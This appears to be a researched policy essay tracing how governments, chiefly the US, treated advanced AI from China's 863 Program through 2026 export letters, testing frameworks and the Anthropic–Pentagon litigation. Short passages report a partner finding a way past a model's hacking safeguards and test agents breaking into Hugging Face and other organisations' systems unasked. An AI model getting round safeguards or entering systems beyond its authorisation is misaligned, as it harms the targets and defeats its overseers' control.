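The Chinese state had backed advanced technology on scientists' advice before. In March 1986 four scientists who had worked on the country's nuclear weapons, missiles and satellites wrote to its leader, Deng Xiaoping, urging him to invest in strategically important fields. They were reacting largely to President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for space-based missile defences, which they expected to advance many American technologies at once. Deng endorsed the idea and told government departments to start planning immediately, according to China Daily's *Program's origin began at symposium in Hebei*.

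The programme began that November and took its name, 863, from the year and month of the letter. It covered seven fields, including space, lasers, biology and information technology, and one of its projects was on intelligent computers. In *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*, China's Ministry of Science and Technology stresses that Deng approved it personally. In securitization terms, the enabling audience was Deng alone, whom the scientists could reach by letter.

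A signal of AI's strategic importance came in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program by the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, and the Chinese authorities blocked most live coverage. On 8 July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth a trillion yuan, or about $150 billion. The plan was mostly economic, though it also called on civilian and military researchers to share their results.

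Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had run Google's Chinese business, popularised the idea that AlphaGo was China's "Sputnik moment". Two professors who had advised the Chinese government made the same comparison to the *New York Times* in 2017, so it had some support from people close to the decision. But the dates support only a weaker claim. China's legislature approved a five-year plan that included AI on 16 March 2016, the day after Lee Sedol's last game, and officials had been drafting it for months. In May 2016 four government bodies issued a three-year programme for the AI industry. That October the Obama administration published a national plan for AI research, which gave Chinese officials another reason to write one. The match against Ke Jie ended six weeks before the 2017 plan appeared, which is little time to prepare a national strategy.

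AlphaGo probably made China's AI plan more ambitious and more urgent, but Chinese officials were already developing an AI policy. The comparison with Sputnik partly holds, because Eisenhower had also made missiles a priority two years before the satellite flew. However, Sputnik forced a reluctant president to reorganise the government, while there is little sign that Chinese leaders needed to be persuaded about AI.

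### Project Maven and the Schmidt commission

In April 2017, before the Chinese plan came out, Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work set up Project Maven to have software pick out objects in drone video, because the armed forces were recording far more than their analysts could watch. When Google's role as one of the contractors became public in 2018, thousands of its employees signed a letter of protest, and the company announced that it would not renew the contract. The government did not punish Google, and other companies took over the work.

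In August 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was its chair and Work was his deputy. Its 15 members also included senior executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google's cloud business, all of which sold computing services to the government or hoped to. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission concluded that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the age of AI. It wanted the government to double its spending on non-military AI research each year, reaching $32 billion in 2026. The members' commercial interests in this proposal are as obvious as the chip makers' were in 1987. But the commission also recommended tighter controls on chip-making equipment, which would reduce American suppliers' sales.

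Even Schmidt was unsure how many of its technological ties with China the United States should cut. Phenomenal World quotes him asking in 2022 whether the figure should be 15 percent or 85 percent.

The law that created the commission also contained the Export Control Reform Act. When the Commerce Department asked for comment on which emerging technologies to control, companies and universities warned that broad limits on AI would drive research abroad. Much of the field already published its methods. In January 2020 the department restricted one narrow kind of AI software, used to train neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images. It did not restrict general-purpose models, and American companies released several generations of them over the next few years.

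### Executive Order 14110

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and of the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023 brought these models to officials' attention. Bruce Reed, a senior White House aide, told the Associated Press that President Biden had seen a *Mission: Impossible* film with an AI as the villain, and that it had given him more to worry about. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Most of it instructed government agencies, but one part required companies developing sufficiently large models to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the finished models from theft, and the results of their safety tests.

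The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act. The administration used the act's less familiar power to collect information from industry, rather than its power to put defence orders first. Republicans objected that Congress had passed the law to deal with shortages, not to supervise software. Supporters could answer that the Commerce Department had used the same power for years to survey defence suppliers, and that the order only required companies to report and did not block any releases.

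The threshold was 10²⁶ operations over the whole of a model's training. A common approximation for the computation C is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of words or word fragments in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion fragments of training data would just cross the threshold. Companies also had to report computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Such a cluster could in theory reach 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days, and in about a month at a more realistic 40 percent of its peak speed. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

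Outside analysts estimated that GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a fifth of the general threshold. If the computation used for the largest models doubled every six months, the formula from the history of computer export controls gives 6 × log₂(5), or about 14 months, before a model crossed the threshold, around the middle of 2024. The first models that analysts put clearly above it came out in early 2025, after President Trump had revoked the order on 20 January, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports but never finished it.

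### The October 2024 memorandum

Biden's order had also asked for a separate policy on AI and national security, which he signed as a memorandum on 24 October 2024. He told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, and the intelligence agencies to help protect American AI companies from foreign spies. The AI Safety Institute, a testing body the Commerce Department set up after the 2023 order, was to be the companies' main contact in government. It would test whether new models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The NSA and the Department of Energy would run classified tests for cyber and nuclear risks.

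The memorandum treated leading models as national assets but did not require companies to submit them for testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed voluntary agreements with the institute that August. Trump left the memorandum in place until he replaced it in June 2026, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026).

### The rule on model weights

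Once a model is trained, anyone who copies its parameters, or weights, can run it on their own computers. In January 2025, as part of the AI diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security created the first export control on the weights of general-purpose models. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), it covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations whose developers kept the weights private. The rule also exempted a private model if the most powerful published model had used more computation. The threshold would therefore rise automatically as open models improved, unlike the old limits on computer speed.

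The control would not have affected ordinary foreign customers, who send questions to a model over the internet and receive answers while the weights stay on the company's servers. But Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that controls on weights do affect a company's foreign employees, because giving them access counts as a deemed export. It was uncertain whether remote use of American technology counted as an export, so in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring it under export law.

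On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI diffusion rule, the Commerce Department told its staff not to enforce it and promised a formal repeal later (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). A year later, GAO found that the department had not taken the steps needed for a repeal and that the rule was still legally in effect (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). Rozenshtein writes that Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office, but the order Trump revoked on his first day was a separate measure.

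The Bureau of Industry and Security officially repealed the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal covered the entry for model weights. That control had been law for 22 months, but the bureau states in the repeal that it never enforced the rule.

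### Promotion in 2025

The new administration wanted American AI to spread. Three days after taking office, Trump signed an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. In late January 2025 the investor Marc Andreessen called the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry but did not put controls on American models. In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, which aimed to speed up data centre construction and to sell chips, models and software together to friendly countries. In November Trump launched the Genesis Mission, under which the Department of Energy would combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research. The next month he signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that set up a team at the Justice Department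 to challenge state laws on AI.

The security work continued with less publicity. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. But the centre kept its voluntary agreements with companies, and the Action Plan gave it the job of testing leading models for national security risks. The plan also called for agreements to give the Pentagon priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency.

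Britain made a similar change in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It had founded the institute at its international AI summit in November 2023, and companies gave it access to their models voluntarily. The European Union passed a binding law, the AI Act, which since August 2025 has required developers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. European legislators wrote the act mainly as a product safety law and exempted AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

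### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, had been working closely with the security agencies. It held a top-secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military customers allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these contractual prohibitions. These facts were undisputed, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

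In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI made possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that the armed forces obey the law and that a supplier should not have a veto over them. In January 2026 he ordered the department to put the "any lawful use" term into all its AI contracts.

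The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but told the company to accept the new term by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

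Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with the company. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

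Judge Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. The two threats are easier to reconcile if the concern was dependency, since the armed forces may badly need a product and still worry that its maker could limit how they use it. That worry would be a good reason to buy from several suppliers, as the Air Force did with rockets after *Challenger*, but it does not by itself explain why other federal agencies and defence contractors should stop dealing with the company. Google faced no such penalty when it left Project Maven in 2018.

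### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. One law, section 3252 of the US Code's title on the armed forces, concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person". The case under section 3252 went to Judge Lin in California, and the case under the 2018 act went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

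| 2026 | California (section 3252) | Washington (2018 act) |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Judge temporarily blocks the designation and the wider bans | |
| April | Government appeals | Court refuses to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Judge rules for Anthropic on most claims | |
| 25 September | | Court rules for the government, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

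Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. Officials first argued that Anthropic might have a secret way into its deployed models. They later backed away from this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. They were left arguing that they could not trust the company. Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation and had told it the two sides were "very close". She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers.

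The Washington court gave more weight to the government's judgment. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a limited financial loss to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during an active conflict, MeriTalk reported. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Those two, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, formed the majority in September, holding that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a risk covered by the 2018 act. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

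Anthropic argues that this reading gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (petition described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The words "any person" help the government because they do not limit the act to foreign enemies. But the act still requires a risk of sabotage or manipulation, and a company that openly states its terms and offers to leave would be an unusual source of that risk.

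By 20 November 2026, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless it agrees, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, even though the California court struck down the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

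## Frontier AI, April to December 2026

While Anthropic and the Pentagon fought in court, other officials grew alarmed by what the company's newest model could do. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at hacking that the company did not release it to the public. The Trump administration had spent its first year removing controls on AI models. In the eight months after the announcement, it asked companies to submit new models for testing, forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models for at least two weeks, and reportedly asked laboratories to stop one line of mathematical research.

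Nearly all of these measures depended on the companies' consent. The table lists the main events and classifies each by how the state treated the technology.

| 2026 | Event | Form of state treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order sets up a secret test and voluntary access before release | Control of domestic release, by consent |
| 5 June | Memorandum on military and intelligence use of AI | Priority and security funding |
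| 12 June | Commerce Department requires licences for foreign access to two Anthropic models | Control of foreign access and, in effect, of domestic release |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits a new model to a few partners at the government's request | Control of domestic release, by consent |
| 30 June | Commerce Department lifts the licence requirement | Reversal |
| August | Officials finish the testing framework but do not publish it | Control of domestic release, by consent |
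| 8 September | Security agencies warn that Chinese companies are copying American models | Warning about foreign access, with no new control |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord on safety | Control of domestic production, by consent |
| Autumn | NSA reportedly asks laboratories to pause work on breaking encryption | Secrecy, by consent |
| Late November | CBS News reports that the government may buy a stake in Nvidia | Ownership, under discussion |

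### Mythos as the signal

To break into a well-defended system, a hacker often needs a flaw that the system's maker does not know about. Such a flaw is called a zero-day because the maker has had no days to fix it. Mythos could both find these flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own software first.

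Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported in early May that a rival model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already matched Mythos. If so, controlling one company's model could not have kept the capability scarce for long.

The White House nevertheless changed course within a month. According to Axios, officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans for an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models before release. Some officials wanted the government to have early access to models but no power to block them. The Commerce Department signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Two months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the White House was also drafting guidance to help agencies get around the designation and use the company's new models for defence.

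People at the companies told Axios that they were cooperating, partly to avoid harsher measures.

### The May draft and Executive Order 14409

President Trump was due to issue the order in May but cancelled it, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness. He signed a narrower version on 2 June. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* traces much of the change to David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI chief but still advised the president. Some officials had wanted mandatory testing, but Sacks secured a voluntary scheme, a shorter testing period and a promise that the order would apply only to advanced models. He and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, also pushed for a clause against licensing. Trump was not keen on the earlier draft either, so Sacks may have been arguing more with officials than with the president.

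The Federal Register published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to build a system that would work as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is still working on counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials run a classified test of the model's hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides whether it is above the threshold.
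3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public might have to wait considerably longer.

This threshold is based on a model's hacking ability, whereas the one in President Biden's 2023 order was based on the amount of computation used in training. A hacking test measures the ability that worries officials, and more efficient training methods do not make it obsolete. But developers could calculate for themselves whether they had passed the 2023 threshold of 10²⁶ operations, while under the new system they cannot know where a model stands unless officials tell them.

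The order also moved the main responsibility from the Commerce Department to the security agencies. Biden's 2024 memorandum had made the department's AI Safety Institute the companies' main contact. Trump had the NSA decide which models were covered, and put the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security in charge of designing the framework. The order required the Commerce Department only to be available for consultation.

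The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to several gaps. A major developer could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find the dangers. The order provided no new money. It told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI had found, but the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for it. Collecting sensitive details about the best models in government systems would also give foreign spies a new target.

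Sacks and Baasch got the clause they wanted, which bars anyone from reading that section of the order as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But it does not forbid officials from using other laws, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The memorandum on military and intelligence use

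On 5 June Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), replacing Biden's memorandum. The new memorandum directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt the best commercial models quickly, from several suppliers, and to build high-security computing centres to run them. The White House's *Fact Sheet* also describes a reserve of outside experts the government could call on, and a new directive on autonomous weapons.

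Much of the memorandum deals with dependence on AI companies. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces rely on. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, officials had raised the fear that the company could do this to Claude. The White House blamed Biden's memorandum for "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". The Pentagon had already begun to buy AI from more suppliers, and in May it announced agreements with eight companies to run their models on classified networks.

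### The June letter to Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use. It was in the same class as Mythos but had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, a version without the safeguards on hacking, to selected customers.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could access either model, and it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

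On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain trusted American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. The letter did not restore access to Fable 5, so the model with fewer safeguards returned before the public version.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to restore the restrictions if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed.

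### The legal grounds

The Commerce Department can tell a company privately, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that a particular export needs a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment that usually precedes a new rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before it issued a public rule. No earlier letter had covered every foreign national in the world.

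*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

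Each legal basis for the letter has a weakness. The regulation on military intelligence covers only named countries, but the letter also barred Canadians and Britons. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials factual grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services, but it finds no precedent for imposing a worldwide requirement on those grounds. To use the 2018 act, the department had to treat the model as "technology", which the law defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, but the letter did not identify that item. The AI diffusion rule had earlier controlled only a model's weights.

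The harder question was whether someone who types a prompt into a model on an American server has received an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export if the software's code and underlying technology stayed where they were. The cloud computing industry relied on this advice, which was still on the department's website in June 2026. Mayer Brown adds that Congress would hardly be considering a bill to bring remote access under export law if the department already had the power. This suggests that the department lacked the power but does not prove it, because legislators also pass bills to settle doubts.

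Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter's legal grounds were public, thought the government's legal authority was at least plausible and described three things the order might control. If the order controlled the model's weights, it would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the people needed to repair the fault. If it controlled dangerous answers, such as working attack code, these might count as technology for carrying out cyberattacks, but a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers. The most ambitious reading was that the order controlled all access to a running model, and Anthropic had to comply with that reading.

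No court settled the matter while the controls were in force. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the letter set aside. Lutnick then lifted the controls, which probably made a ruling less likely. The government had similarly changed its encryption rules in 1999 and 2000, before the courts had resolved *Bernstein*.

### How dangerous was Fable 5?

Both sides agreed that someone had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had found the method, and that it made a cyber weapon operable. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and officials turned to export controls as a last resort.

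Anthropic described a narrow technique that had found a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government had known about them before the launch, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them too.

Neither side published enough for outsiders to check. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, restricting only Anthropic's models did little for security. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was still fighting Anthropic in court, welcomed the order as proof that he had been right to expel the company from the Pentagon. This made the order look like part of a feud. But two weeks later the administration also asked OpenAI, which was on much better terms with it, to hold back a new model. Officials therefore seem to have been worried about the capability, even if their quarrel with Anthropic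 affected how harshly they acted.

Lutnick's terms for lifting the controls suggest that he also wanted cooperation. They dealt mainly with Anthropic's future conduct and did not require it to make the models less capable.

Securitization theory suggests that claims of a threat to national survival would come before such a drastic step. Sacks's talk of a cyber weapon partly fits. But the most dramatic public comparison came only on 30 June, the day the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5, when John Ratcliffe, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency, likened the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

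### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, having already shown it to the government. At officials' request, the company released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called this "bad news", said that OpenAI had planned an open launch, and wrote that the process was not quite the best one. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

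No law required OpenAI to wait. The administration's testing framework did not yet exist, and there are no reports that the Commerce Department had sent the company a letter. OpenAI had seen Anthropic lose both its models overnight, and within two weeks it accepted a delay, which was much less damaging than Anthropic's loss.

### The unpublished August framework

By 3 August officials had finished the framework that Trump's order required, and the White House invited companies to a meeting the next day to discuss it. CBS News could not get details of its contents for *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would exempt cheaper models whose weights anyone can download. The exemption spares small developers, but it is risky because nobody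 can recall weights once people have copied them. A company can still switch off a model on its own servers, as Anthropic did.

The White House kept the text secret. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, it was still unpublished on 10 September, and it remained so in mid-October. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the government to release it, and several senators wrote to the administration asking for information. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, objects that the large companies have read the rules while most open-source developers have not. Keeping the NSA's test secret is easy to justify, because publishing it would show hackers what to aim for and developers how to pass. Secrecy is harder to justify for companies' deadlines and rights, or for the list of agencies involved.

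### Is the framework a licensing system?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, Adam Conner argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. The government sets the standard, helps to choose the first users and decides when the public may have the model. The June letter showed what might happen to a company that refused. But Conner thinks the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to overrule the president. Without such rules, he warns, a president could favour a company in which his family had invested, or give only one political party a new model before an election.

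The administration can reply that no developer needs permission. The June order does not make it an offence to sell a model without a licence, as a licensing law would. Officials would need separate legal authority to stop a release. The authority they used against Anthropic covers only foreign access, so a company that could reliably limit a model to Americans might have kept it on sale in June.

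Later reporting supports Conner. VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and sometimes slows them down. He also wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the models or his sources, so readers cannot tell whether officials gave orders or companies took advice.

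The clearest test would be for a leading company to release a covered model against the government's wishes, but there has been no public example since June. For the largest developers, the framework therefore probably works much like licensing, but without the protections a licensing law normally provides. A company refused a licence could usually demand reasons and go to court, whereas under a voluntary scheme it has no formal refusal to challenge.

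In October, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, allies would need Washington's consent to test American models.

Congress has been slower than the White House. Conner describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these problems. Days before the June letter, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

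### Agents that broke into other companies

The June order was about people who might use AI for hacking. In July, OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of a large number of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, though nobody had asked them to.

Anthropic also disclosed incidents in which its agents had entered other organisations' systems. These events added to public pressure before the November elections. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development.

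### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump met technology executives at the White House and published an agreement with six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (which the White House later listed as SpaceX). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives its title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Trump had told agencies that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the title refers to AI in general, not to machines smarter than people.

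The companies promised to build strong internal controls, to hire independent auditors to check whether their systems worked as intended, and to keep their models from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) quotes Trump comparing the agreement to a constitution. The agreement has no legal force, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* classes it as self-regulation.

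Under the June order, the NSA tests whether a model would help a hostile user, while the accord deals mainly with models that escape their makers' control. An auditor under the accord also looks at how a company works before and after a launch, rather than at one model for up to 30 days.

Trump put a task force called the Super Intelligence Force in charge of the accord, and it adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the NSA and the other intelligence agencies. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role in testing models almost certainly helped Clayton get the job. Clayton's appointment gave those who wanted AI treated as a security matter a supporter with direct access to the president and to the government's best codebreakers.

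The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force and the six companies agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets them out. By 31 December each company must form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. By 31 January 2027 each company must have minimum internal standards in place. The wording on oversight is weaker. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

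The accord did not give the government a share in any company. In late November it was reported that the government might buy a stake in Nvidia, which signed the accord but mainly sells chips. Such a stake would make the government part-owner of a supplier to the companies whose models it tests.

### Chinese copying and European dependence

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an advisory on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" by Chinese companies. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Commerce Department had spent years trying to keep chips from Chinese AI developers, and the advisory addressed another way those developers could catch up.

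Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service. It needs no access to a model's weights, so the export control in Biden's diffusion rule would not have stopped it. The advisory imposed no controls, but a control on remote use might stop distillation, which gives officials a reason to want the power they claimed in the June letter.

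The June letter exposed Europe's dependence on American AI, because customers in the European Union lost Anthropic's best models overnight under an American order they could not appeal. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and said it strengthened the case for the Union to have its own AI. France had reached the same conclusion about computers in the 1960s and satellite launches in the 1970s. Meanwhile, European regulators were gaining power over the same companies, as the AI Act's timetable allowed the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026.

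### Encryption and the request to stop research

During 2026, AI models became able to solve mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. The security of RSA and other public-key encryption depends on problems of this kind being hard to solve.

Two sets of findings became public within a week, and many people confused them. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on structured lattices, the mathematics behind new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. An unreleased Claude model had found the attack, which needs a quantum computer and which independent cryptographers judged impractical. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced, without giving details, that several AI companies had privately disclosed other discoveries, which affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *The world is not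 ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed on 5 December that each had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said these weaknesses do not affect the new standards.

The three agencies said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", while the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to the new standards at once. These statements can both be true, because replacing encryption takes years and foreign agencies are already storing messages that they hope to decrypt later. Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that the NSA did not say in its guidance that anyone had broken the older methods, and that it suggested RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap. In June, Trump had already ordered civilian agencies to finish the change by 2035, with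 earlier deadlines for their most important systems.

Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the NSA's advice. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, said such a warning from the agency was quite rare (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply.

VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They had not broken the encryption in general use but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration privately asked them to pause this work, partly because Chinese spies might steal the results.

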